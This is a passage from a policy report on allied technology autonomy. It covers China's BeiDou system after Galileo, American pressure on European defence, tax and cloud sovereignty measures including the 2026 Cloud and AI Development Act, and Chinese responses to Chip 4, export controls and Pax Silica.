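| April 2007 | | First satellite in medium orbit |
| 2009 | | China starts the project for a global system |
| 2012 | | Regional passive service |
| 2020 | | Global service |

Several Chinese experts have attributed BeiDou, or its awkward choice of frequencies, to Europe's conduct. Shen Dingli of Fudan University told The Christian Science Monitor (*China asserts itself in GPS turf war*, 2009) that China felt it had not been "treated equally" and that Europe had made it realise it did not need Galileo. At a Brussels meeting reported in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company, said "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". China also expanded its plans for BeiDou. eoPortal describes the original plan as four satellites in geosynchronous orbit, two of them spares, whereas the global project that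 began in 2009 was planned to have 35.

China was already building the passive BeiDou system two years before the ministers discussed excluding it from Galileo. Most of the dates come from the Chinese government, which has an interest in presenting BeiDou as the result of steady planning. *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*, a 2016 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, traces the three-step path to a global system back to the late twentieth century. China's order for atomic clocks is better evidence, because the account of it comes from the seller. Pascal Rochet, head of the Swiss company Temex, told SpaceNews in June 2006 that the clocks seemed to be for a constellation of about 21 satellites. China was therefore buying parts for a large system while it was still a member of the Galileo Joint Undertaking. Chinese officials saw no contradiction, and told the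 Europeans that Galileo was commercial and Compass military.

How much China learned from Galileo is harder to establish. The 2013 Reuters investigation *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* concluded that BeiDou's know-how came from the partnership with the EU. The training centre in Beijing and the experts in Brussels presumably helped. The clocks are weaker evidence, since Temex sold them commercially and needed only Swiss export approval, so China might have been able to buy them without joining Galileo. They were about three times less accurate than the rubidium clocks meant for Galileo, and the supplier could not export Galileo's best clocks without the European Space Agency's consent. Rochet expected Chinese engineers to match his company's rubidium clocks within three or four years.

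Exclusion cannot have caused BeiDou, then, but it may have led China to build a larger system or to build it sooner. The launch record does not settle this. China launched one satellite of the new system in 2007, none in 2008, one in 2009 and five in 2010. Because satellites take years to build, the increase in 2010 could reflect either a decision made after China's exclusion in 2006 or the programme it had begun in 2004. China also could not count on GPS in a war over Taiwan, which was a stronger reason to hurry than its treatment by Europe.

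Britain's experience during Brexit suggests that exclusion alone is seldom enough to make a country build its own system. The EU barred Britain from secure work on Galileo's encrypted signal, and in 2018 the British government announced plans for its own satellite navigation system. It abandoned them in 2020 because of the cost. China, by contrast, already had satellites, engineers and a frequency claim when Europe shut it out.

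### Offering Beijing a limited place

In this report's terms, Beijing bandwagoned from 2003 to 2006 and then probably accelerated, though the evidence for acceleration is weak. The two phases overlapped, because China was building its own system throughout its membership of Galileo. It also later adopted part of the allied standard. BeiDou's newer open signal, which China published in 2017, has the same centre frequency and nearly the same shape as the civil signal shared by GPS and Galileo, so one receiver can easily use all three.

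Allies who offer Beijing a limited place in a project should therefore not expect it to give up its own programme. They may gain customers and a common standard, but Galileo brought in little Chinese money and Europe had to defend the partnership to Washington. The terms of entry also matter. The 2003 agreement left access to the encrypted signal to later negotiation, and China lost its seat in the management within about two years of taking it up. A Commission official at the Brussels meeting acknowledged that Chinese participation in EU research fell across the board afterwards. An offer that ruled out secure functions from the start might have attracted Beijing less, but would have given it less reason to feel cheated. Europe would also have done better to settle the frequencies with China while it still wanted something from Galileo.

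## Washington and European autonomy in defence and digital technology, 1998 to 2026

With Airbus and Galileo, American officials had a single product to object to. Since 1998 they have also faced a wider European ambition to make military decisions, regulate technology companies and spend public money without American consent. An allied AI pole would probably involve all three.

### Albright's conditions for European defence

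In December 1998 Tony Blair and Jacques Chirac met at Saint-Malo and declared that the EU needed the capacity for autonomous military action. Within days the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, set out the conditions for American support in a Financial Times article. Europeans were not to decouple their decisions from NATO's, duplicate NATO's planning, command structures and procurement, or discriminate against NATO members outside the EU, such as Turkey and Norway.

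The EU could avoid decoupling and discrimination by consulting NATO and inviting Turkey and Norway to take part. Avoiding duplication was much harder to reconcile with autonomy, because an EU without its own planners had to borrow them. An arrangement completed in March 2003 let it use NATO's planners and equipment for its own operations. That April, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a separate EU headquarters near Brussels. The American ambassador to NATO reacted with alarm, Britain also opposed the plan, and the Europeans settled for a small planning cell. American opposition worked mainly because Britain, a large member state, shared it. The EU opened a modest permanent headquarters in 2017, the year after Britain voted to leave.

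### The 2019 letter on the European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund pays companies from several EU countries to research and develop weapons together. In May 2019, two US under secretaries, Ellen Lord at the Pentagon and Andrea Thompson at the State Department, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini. They argued that the fund's draft rules would undo decades of transatlantic integration in the defence industry, and hinted that Washington might restrict European companies in return.

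They objected mainly to two rules. A European subsidiary of an American company could receive money only if its host government guaranteed that the parent could not interfere or see sensitive information. The results of a project also had to stay free of control by any outside country. American export law often gives Washington a say over where a weapon containing American technology may go, so a project that used such technology might not qualify. Mogherini replied that Europe's defence market was already more open than the American one and that American companies won most of its international contracts.

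The EU adopted the fund's rules in April 2021 with both restrictions intact, so American companies got no easier access to it. The EU did cut the fund's budget from a proposed €13 billion to about €8 billion, but as part of a general budget deal. Washington gained more on PESCO, a separate framework for joint military projects that the letter also covered. In November 2020 EU governments agreed that outside countries could exceptionally join individual projects. In May 2021 they admitted the United States, Canada and Norway to a project that makes it easier to move troops across Europe and that needed American cooperation.

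The EU has since applied similar restrictions to far larger sums. In May 2025 it adopted SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans, which generally limits parts from outside the EU and a few associated countries to 35% of a product's cost. Canada negotiated entry to the programme that December.

### The French digital tax

Washington used stronger measures when a European government taxed American companies directly. In July 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies' French revenue from advertising and online marketplaces. It covered about thirty groups, most of them American. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 investigation before President Macron signed the law, and in December it found that the tax discriminated against American companies.

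USTR first proposed duties of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and handbags. France then postponed collecting its tax for most of 2020 while governments negotiated a global tax agreement at the OECD. In July 2020 USTR settled on 25% duties on $1.3 billion of goods but delayed them for six months. France resumed collection late that year, and in January 2021 USTR suspended the duties before any importer had paid them. In October 2021 Washington agreed with France and four other governments to drop its tariff threats while they put the global tax into effect.

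The global tax never came into force and France kept its own. Canada, which depends far more on American trade, cancelled its digital tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. This suggests that the same threat works better on a single exposed country than on a member of a large trade bloc. A tariff on French goods risks retaliation from the whole EU, which sets trade policy for all its members.

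The threat has continued to affect European plans. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. By October the EU was considering a tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American ones.

### Gaia-X and cloud certification

Cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over a network, matters for AI because many developers train and run their models on rented machines. In June 2020, France and Germany presented Gaia-X as the basis of a European cloud. It was an association that would write common standards, rather than own data centres, so that customers could combine services from different European providers and switch between them.

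Within a year the Gaia-X association had admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members, along with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Only European companies could sit on its board, but the American ones could work on its technical rules. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that Gaia-X was entrenching the companies it should have challenged. Gaia-X's later certificates included a top level for providers outside the reach of foreign law. The American government had little visible role, so Gaia-X is a poor example of a superpower absorbing a project. The association chose to admit the foreign companies, partly because European customers already used their services.

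The EU's cybersecurity agency was drafting a common security certificate for cloud services, and in 2022 France and others pushed for a sovereignty requirement for its highest level. Providers would need their headquarters in the EU and could not be under foreign control. USTR listed the plan as a trade barrier, and American industry groups lobbied against it. In March 2024 a new draft replaced this requirement with disclosure of where providers kept data and which countries' laws applied to them.

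European divisions probably mattered more than American lobbying here. Propp's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) attributes the failure of France's cloud ambitions to countries committed to free markets, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. The EU has still not adopted the certificate, and the sovereignty requirement came back in a separate law in 2026.

### The Trade and Technology Council

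Between 2021 and 2024 Washington and Brussels also had a forum for avoiding such quarrels, the Trade and Technology Council. American cabinet members and European commissioners met six times, and working groups covered subjects such as chips, export controls and AI. Officials produced a joint plan for measuring AI risks and a system for warning each other of chip shortages.

The two sides had agreed at the start that the Council would not limit either's right to regulate, so it could not settle the disputes over digital rules or cloud sovereignty. It was most useful on shared problems, above all Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The second Trump administration let the Council lapse.

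### From the December 2025 threat to Puzder's warnings

In August 2025 the EU and the United States published the terms of a trade deal that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. Days later Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies, and to restrict exports to them of American chips, which European AI depends on.

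On 16 December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept "discriminating" against American ones. Most of the nine possible targets it named were large companies with substantial American business, such as SAP, Siemens, DHL and Spotify, but the list also included Mistral AI. Mistral presumably had far less to lose in the American market than SAP, so its inclusion was probably symbolic. The threat is still the clearest case of American officials targeting a European AI developer, although their complaint was about lawsuits, taxes and fines, which Mistral did not control. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital regulation, from entering the United States.

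In February 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling American diplomats to oppose foreign data sovereignty laws, such as those that require companies to keep data inside a country. The department argued that such laws raise costs, weaken security and hold back AI and cloud services. The instruction applied worldwide and went further than the December threat because it covered laws that governments were still considering.

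The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, applied the same policy to the Commission's forthcoming package on technological sovereignty. Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration* (2026) reports that he said its measures would be protectionist and put the partnership at risk, and that he recommended deregulation and collaboration on AI and chips. A Commission spokesman replied on 7 May, "It's not about the United States, it's about Europe."

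On 5 June, two days after the Commission published the package, Puzder admitted he had not yet studied it but worried that Europe was trying to "decouple". In Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China* (2026), he says Europe is too far behind in AI to catch up alone but can do so "by partnering with the United States". This is close to an offer of absorption, although Puzder did not say what Europe would control in a partnership.

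### How the Cloud and AI Development Act works

The Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026 covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Its main element is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the explanation attached to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers hold 15% of the European cloud market, down from 29% in 2017. The American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold more than 70%.

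The Commission is concerned about this for two reasons. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American providers even when the data is in Europe. American sanctions could also force a provider to cut off a European customer, which Europeans call the "kill switch". Europeans saw a small example in 2025, when Washington sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court. Propp notes that the sanctions cut the officials off from Visa, Mastercard and Amazon.

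Part of the Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to ensure that, by 2030, operators get all their permits in under 18 months. It would also fund research on frontier AI. Another part would sort cloud services into four levels to determine which providers governments can use. The shares of contracts below are the Commission's estimates, reported by Propp.

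| Level | What the provider must show, in addition to the level below | Share of public contracts | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU keeps the data on servers there, and no foreign law makes it report software flaws to a foreign government before anyone exploits them | About 70% | Mostly yes, though American reporting rules may cause trouble |
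| 2 | No foreign government can read the data or stop the service | About 20% | Only if it can overcome the CLOUD Act and sanctions law |
| 3 | No foreign country or company controls the provider | Under 10% | No, unless the Commission approves its home country |
| 4 | No foreign country controls the provider's components and products, and the service has the highest European security certificate | About 1% | No |

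Each government would assess its own activities within a year of the Act's entry into force and choose the level each activity needs. A city library's website might need only Level 1, while a police database might need Level 3. The Commission could overrule a choice it thought too lax. Providers would assess themselves for Level 1 and pay for an independent audit for the other levels. A government whose provider fell short would have up to 12 months to switch providers.

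If an American company served the police from a data centre in Frankfurt, its German subsidiary could probably reach Level 1. To reach Level 2, the subsidiary would have to show that its parent could neither read the data nor stop the service, even under an American court order. It would fail Level 3 because its parent is American. A French company running Google's software on its own machines might pass Level 3 but would struggle at Level 4. Advanced AI services in general may be unable to reach Level 4 if the Commission applies the rule on components strictly, because Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia's chips.

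A government could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The Commission could also open Level 3 to providers from an approved country. That country would need adequate data protection and limits on official access to data, and it could not force providers to interrupt services, withhold advanced technology or apply sanctions that European law does not recognise. The sanctions condition alone would probably rule out the United States. An approved country would also have to open its cloud market and public contracts to European companies.

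Canadian, Japanese or British providers in an allied AI pole would have to meet these conditions too. Propp mentions a case in which Canadian prosecutors ordered the French company OVH to hand over data, so even a close partner might not qualify easily. Industry associations from Canada, Japan and Australia joined American ones in asking EU governments to revise the Act. European rules strict enough to exclude American companies could therefore also make it harder for a pole's members to buy from each other.

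### The Section 301 announcement and the position in December 2026

Propp wrote in late June that the second Trump administration had not yet retaliated over trade on behalf of American technology companies, and tentatively expected the Act to cause no major trade fight. American cloud companies had complained privately to the Commerce Department, which had quietly begun talking to European officials. A confrontation came a month later, over the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of the largest online platforms.

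*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that members of Congress had already urged Trump to investigate that law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. He said the fines on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He complained about the fines and does not seem to have mentioned the cloud proposal.

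A presidential post does not by itself start a Section 301 case. USTR has to publish a notice, consult the foreign government and take comments, and it normally has twelve months to decide. No finding or tariff over European digital rules appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Another case, easily confused with this one, has moved faster. On 25 November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports a proposed tariff of 15% for the EU, with a hearing on 25 January 2027 and duties possible in February or March. American officials complain about export finance. The EU rejects the finding, although the proposed rate equals the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal. The administration has used Section 301 widely since the Supreme Court struck down its earlier tariffs, including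 in July against more than 60 countries over forced labour. Much of the tariff pressure on Europe would therefore exist even without a European plan for digital autonomy. A separate digital tariff would be more serious, because it would probably break the 15% ceiling.

The cloud proposal still needs approval from both the European Parliament and the member governments. Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), and a week later European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to choose their levels, and some would still be changing providers in late 2029.

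### Objections to regulation and objections to capacity

American officials have objected to very different measures pursued in the name of European autonomy. Some tax or regulate American companies, some keep them out of public contracts, and others only add to what Europe can build or run for itself.

| European measure | Main effect | American government's response |
|---|---|---|
| French digital tax, 2019 | Taxes American companies | Section 301 finding; tariffs ordered, then suspended |
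| Fines under EU digital laws, 2025–2026 | Regulate American companies | Tariff threats and the Section 301 announcement |
| European Defence Fund, 2019–2021 | Limits who can receive public money | Warning letter with a hint of retaliation |
| Cloud certificate, 2022–2024 | Would have limited who could sell to governments | Complaints through trade reports and diplomacy |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, 2026 | Limits some public contracts and adds capacity | Public warnings and quiet talks |
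| EU supercomputers and AI gigafactories | Add capacity | No visible attempt to stop them; a promise of American chip sales in the 2025 trade deal |

Washington reacted most strongly where American companies were already losing money and least where Europe was buying American equipment to build something new. Its reactions to Japan's computer and chip programmes in the 1980s followed the same pattern. On this evidence, Washington would probably tolerate a pole that bought American chips and sold its models on the open market, at least at first. It would be more likely to threaten tariffs if the members taxed American AI companies or reserved large public contracts for the pole.

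However, European capacity has so far been too small to threaten American companies, so Washington's tolerance may not last if a project succeeds. American officials have also threatened European projects over European regulation. The December 2025 threat would have punished Mistral for that regulation, and Trump's threat to withhold chips would have punished every European computing project. A pole based in the EU could therefore suffer in a dispute over app stores even if Washington had no complaint about the pole itself.

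### The American and European arguments

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, makes the fullest American case. It argues that security depends on how a provider builds and runs its service, so governments should test the technology and ignore the owner's nationality. It also regards many European digital rules as trade barriers that fall on the most successful American companies. In 2021 it estimated that a one-point rise on its index of data restrictions reduces a country's trade output by 7% over five years. That estimate covers restrictions across a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a rule that would close perhaps a tenth of public cloud contracts.

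The US Chamber of Commerce has made a similar case for companies, objecting to sovereignty rules that exclude suppliers from an allied country. The CCIA, an American technology industry group, responded to the Act on the day it was published with *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The charge of unequal treatment has some merit. FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for approving cloud services, also has tiers, but Propp points out that foreign companies can qualify for its highest one. Several European governments, including France and Ireland, can also demand data held abroad, much as Washington can under the CLOUD Act.

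Europeans answer that a technical test cannot protect them from a lawful American order, since even a well-built service stops if its owner has to obey sanctions. ITIF's argument does not really deal with this, because the owner's nationality determines which government can give the order. Europeans can also point to America's long tradition of "Buy American" rules. The argument for autonomy is therefore strongest for services that a government could not do without, and much weaker for ordinary office software. The Act roughly follows that distinction by leaving about 70% of contracts at Level 1.

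Some European critics think the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act leaves too many contracts open to foreign competition. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the Act will probably preserve the status quo. OVHcloud has estimated that it can reach a competitive size only if 15% of Europe's public procurement is closed to foreign competition. The Act's levels 3 and 4 together would cover less than 11% of contracts, before any exceptions. The comparison is rough because sensitive contracts may be larger than average, but it suggests that the Act would protect some data without creating a rival to Amazon.

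### Does American pressure speed up European autonomy?

Many Europeans believe that American pressure has done more for their autonomy than their own speeches have, and changes since early 2025 offer some support for this view. Propp reports that most of the northern countries that had resisted France now favour building up European technology, and he attributes much of this shift to the court sanctions and Trump's ambition to acquire Greenland. Governments have also changed what they buy or permit. The Dutch government blocked an American company's purchase of the firm that runs the national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act. French officials concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could host the country's health data, but France has since decided to move it to a French provider.

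The pressure did not create the policy, though. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended a cloud and AI act in a report for the Commission in September 2024, two months before Trump's re-election. France had already wanted sovereign clouds for years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have raised European defence spending whoever was US president, although SAFE followed within weeks of Washington's suspension of aid to Ukraine in March 2025.

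American lobbying and tariff threats tend to weaken particular measures, especially those that some allies already dislike. The EU dropped the sovereignty requirement from its cloud certificate, Canada gave up its tax, and the Commission seems to have designed the exceptions in the new Act partly to head off American objections. But European governments become more willing to pay for an alternative when Washington shows that it might cut off something they depend on.

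Even then, political support has grown faster than capacity. The Commission says European providers' share of the cloud market has been stagnant at 15% since 2022, and no contracts have yet moved because of the Act. The EU has not responded to the pressure by breaking completely with the United States, and has joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain grouping.

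## Beijing and allied technology clubs, from Chip 4 to Pax Silica

The EU has joined Pax Silica, the kind of group that Chinese officials have attacked for years. An earlier example is Chip 4, through which Washington tried in 2022 to bring South Korea, Japan and Taiwan together on semiconductors. Beijing pressed Seoul hard to stay out. China's actions after Seoul took part are a useful guide to how seriously an allied AI pole should take Chinese warnings.

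### The Chip 4 proposal

The four economies covered most of the chip supply chain. American companies led in design, Japanese ones in materials, and South Korean and Taiwanese ones in manufacturing. The Biden administration wanted the four governments to coordinate policy, subsidies and research, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*. By July 2022 newspapers were reporting that Washington expected an answer from Seoul by the end of August, although a South Korean official denied there was a deadline.

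Beijing concentrated on South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix supplied much of China's memory and made chips in Chinese factories. On 19 July the foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, predicted that American attempts at decoupling would fail (Global Times, *US' attempt to form exclusive chips grouping will fail*, 2022). Global Times' *China urges S. Korea to care for global industrial and supply chain* (2022) reports that a week later he said China "opposes artificial decoupling of global industries" and told Seoul that trade between the two countries had grown by 26.9% in 2021 to $362.35 billion, and that China, including Hong Kong, bought 60% of South Korea's chip exports.

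China's ambassador in Seoul, Xing Haiming, offered cooperation as well as criticism. In late July he met Yang Hyang-ja, a lawmaker and former Samsung executive who favoured joining Chip 4, and proposed closer cooperation on semiconductors, according to South China Morning Post's *China's ambassador meets with South Korean lawmaker*. In August he said the world's chip supply depended on a "Chip5" that included China. Global Times' *China shouldn't be excluded from world's most important semiconductor supply chain regions* (2022) also paraphrases him as objecting to "exclusive small circles".

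The threats came from the state press. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called South Korean membership "commercial suicide", according to Kang in The Korea Times. Li, in *Why is China so concerned at the prospect of South Korea joining*, cites another of its editorials as saying that nobody should blame China if it took "countermeasures against South Korea". Zhao and Xing made no threats that specific in public. A newspaper's warnings can frighten a foreign government without committing Beijing to act, so they are poor evidence of what officials have decided.

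### Seoul takes part

In August 2022 South Korea confirmed it would attend a preliminary meeting, and said the group was about reliable supply and excluded nobody. Xing's tone then softened. *Preliminary 'Chip 4' meeting expected next week as China monitors* (Jo, 2022) reports that when Yang met Xing again in September, he seemed more interested in where the group was heading than in stopping it. She told him that South Korea relied too heavily on the United States to refuse.

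Officials held the preliminary meeting online that month and the first formal one on 16 February 2023. The formal meeting lasted an hour and mainly covered an early warning system for chip shortages, according to the Taipei Times. No companies took part and export controls were not on the agenda, according to *Fab 4 hold video meeting* (2023), a trade press report. The group does not appear to have announced any later meeting.

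Chinese pressure may have helped to keep Chip 4's agenda harmless to China, since Seoul had reason to avoid provoking its largest customer. But the partners also had their own doubts. Tom's Hardware mentions Samsung's reluctance to share trade secrets. And Washington had little need for Chip 4 to restrict China's chip industry, because it imposed its own export controls in October 2022 and settled the Dutch and Japanese ones in separate talks.

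China does not seem to have retaliated against South Korea over Chip 4. South Korean officials had expected this. Kim's *Why Beijing won't retaliate against Seoul for 'Chip 4'* cites one who said that punishing South Korea would make no sense while American sanctions were already leaving China short of chips. Open Forum's *South Korea stands up to China* adds that the Korean chipmakers were the largest employers in some Chinese provinces. In May 2023 Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, but Micron is American, and South Korean companies stood to gain from the ban. When the Chinese and South Korean trade ministers met in Detroit that month, the Chinese side spoke of strengthening cooperation on supply chains, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Is South Korea once again caught in between the US and China* (2023).

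### The THAAD boycott

South Koreans took the warnings seriously because China had punished them before. In July 2016 Seoul and Washington agreed to deploy THAAD, an American missile defence system, in South Korea. China feared that the system's radar could reach deep into Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* describes the economic pressure that followed. The retailer Lotte had given up land for the missile batteries, and by August 2017 Chinese officials had closed 74 of its 112 Lotte Mart supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged fire safety violations. Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion that year and withdrew its supermarkets from China in 2018. Tourism officials told travel agents by word of mouth to stop selling group tours to South Korea after 15 March 2017. Chinese arrivals fell by 48.3% that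 year, and a South Korean institute estimated the lost revenue at $15.6 billion. Regulators also stopped approving Korean television programmes and video games. Beijing denied organising any of this and attributed it to public anger.

China did not target semiconductors, although they were South Korea's largest export to it. The value of these exports more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, and total Korean exports to China rose by almost 15%. The Asan Forum explains China's choice of targets by comparing what each side would lose. Chinese travel agents could sell trips to Bangkok instead of Seoul, while hotels in Seoul could not quickly replace their Chinese guests. But a Chinese factory without Korean memory chips would have had to stop work.

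The boycott won a political statement from Seoul but did not get the missiles removed. In October 2017 Seoul said that it would accept no more THAAD batteries, join no American regional missile defence system and form no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. In a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, Ernst (2023) argues that Seoul had since broken at least two of these "three noes", by letting American forces upgrade THAAD in October 2022 and by agreeing at Camp David in August 2023 to cooperate closely on security with Washington and Tokyo. China's only response was to protest.

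Ernst concludes that Beijing had learned the limits of coercion. Another possible reason for its restraint is that China needed Korean chips more after the American controls of 2022. Beijing still had other targets and could have restricted tourism again, but it allowed group tours to South Korea to resume eight days before the Camp David summit.

The protection that chips give South Korea may also be weakening. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) reports that two Chinese memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, have narrowed the technical gap with the help of a national chip drive costing more than $150 billion. South Korea bought 47.5% of its rare earths from China in 2024. If China can replace Korean memory chips before South Korea can replace Chinese materials, joining an AI pole could be riskier for Seoul than Chip 4 was.

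### Answers to actual restrictions

Chip 4 did not cut off any of China's supplies, but two US allies soon limited its access to chipmaking equipment. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of equipment, and in September the Netherlands restricted exports of some of its advanced machines. Chinese suppliers could not match much of this equipment.

On 3 July, three days after the Dutch published their rules, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Both metals are used in specialised chips and optical equipment, and China produced nearly all of the world's raw gallium. Recorded exports of both fell to zero in August and then partly recovered. Chinese officials said the licensing rules targeted no particular country, although Wei Jianguo, a retired vice-minister of commerce, called them just a start.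 The timing makes it likely that the rules were retaliation, but Washington was probably the main target, because the American controls had hurt China more than the Dutch or Japanese ones.

China has since used export licences repeatedly. *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* (Camba, 2025) distinguishes this method from an embargo. An embargo stops all sales, while a licensing office can supply one buyer, delay another and reverse its decisions without a new law. Licensing also lets the exporting country keep most of its revenue.

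In April 2025, days after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven categories of medium and heavy rare earths. The rule applied to every country, and some European car suppliers had to halt production even though the EU had not joined the American tariffs. In October China announced much wider rules, which covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any sale for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. *Pax Silica*, from the Hungarian foreign policy institute HIIA, credits the April and October controls with forcing tariff compromises from Washington. Beijing suspended the October rules after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month. It kept the April licensing requirement but began issuing general licences that cover repeated shipments, according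 to Global Times' *China opposes setting 'exclusive blocs' that undermine global trade order* (2026).

The Nexperia dispute brought China its quickest success against a US ally. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because it feared that the company's Chinese owner was moving production and technology to China. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged around 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers on several continents began to run short. China's commerce ministry held the Dutch fully responsible (Global Times, *China slams Dutch side for not fixing Nexperia issue*, 2025) but soon agreed to receive a delegation (Global Times, *MOFCOM urges Dutch side to show sincerity*, 2025). The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

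In these disputes China responded to the loss of machines, export sales or control of a company, and its responses affected more than the country that had caused the loss. Export licensing rules that apply to all countries can hurt a South Korean or German buyer during a dispute between Beijing and Washington, so members of an allied AI pole could lose access to Chinese materials without having done anything to China.

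### What Beijing means by strategic autonomy

Chinese leaders speak very differently about European independence. In April 2021 Xi told the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, that he hoped the EU would judge matters for itself and achieve real strategic autonomy. Two weeks earlier, the EU had imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang alongside Washington. In July 2022 Zhao similarly asked Seoul to act in its own long-term interests. In both cases Beijing wanted an American ally to show its independence by not following Washington.

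One might therefore expect Beijing to oppose technology clubs led by Washington and to welcome projects that reduce US influence. The table compares this expectation with Beijing's past reactions.

| Project | What the rule predicts | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Welcome | Bought aircraft and gained an assembly line |
| Galileo, 2003–2006 | Welcome | Joined, while continuing to build BeiDou |
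| Chip 4, 2022–2023 | Opposition | Criticised it; no visible retaliation |
| EU Tech Sovereignty Package, June 2026 | Welcome | Urged the EU to avoid protectionism |
| EU plan to limit dependence on single suppliers, June 2026 | Welcome, or no objection | Disputed the reasoning behind it |
| EU entry into Pax Silica, June 2026 | Opposition | Held ministerial trade talks four days later |

The Tech Sovereignty Package is the clearest exception. American companies have the most to lose from it, so the rule predicts that China would approve. Instead, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, hoped that the EU would "refrain from adopting protectionist measures". The state newspaper China Daily's editorial *'De-risking' is EU's pretext for protectionism* (2026) went further and accused the EU of seeking a closed digital ecosystem. The editorial took its sharpest criticism of the cloud law from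 the CCIA, an American industry group.

China had its own reasons to object. The package favours European chips. The cloud law, even at its lowest level, also conflicts with China's 2021 rules, which require companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. The law would therefore probably keep most Chinese cloud companies out of government contracts that some American ones could still win.

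Five days later the foreign ministry rejected a European plan, not led by Washington, to stop companies from relying too heavily on particular suppliers. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, questioned why the EU should treat choices that companies had made on cost and efficiency as "over-dependency" (Ji 2026, *China reiterates EU supply-chain links are market-driven*). In late May the ministry had promised "all necessary measures" over new European trade tools (Zhou 2026, *China urges EU to honor commitment to free trade*). This was stronger than Mao's language about the technology package, and it concerned measures aimed at China.

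Beijing responded more mildly when the EU joined an American-led club. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). On 29 June China's commerce minister met the EU trade commissioner in Brussels for the first in a new series of consultations (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)*, 2026). Caixin's *Brussels, Beijing Set Framework for Strained Trade Ties* (2026) reports that the new channel covers export controls. The two sides must have arranged the meeting earlier, but Beijing could have postponed it and did not.

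How a project affects Chinese access therefore predicts Beijing's attitude better than who leads it. Airbus and Galileo both let China take part, while the European measures of 2026 threaten to take away access it already has. American leadership still matters, mainly because Washington usually wants its clubs to exclude China. An AI pole without the United States would remove one Chinese objection, but if it refused Chinese chips, models and investment, Beijing might describe it much as it describes the EU's package.

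### Chinese reactions to Pax Silica

Beijing's first official objection to Pax Silica was more about Taiwan's participation in the opening summit in December 2025 than about AI. On 24 December Peng Qing'en, spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taiwan's government of selling out its competitive industries and the United States of providing a stage for separatists, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

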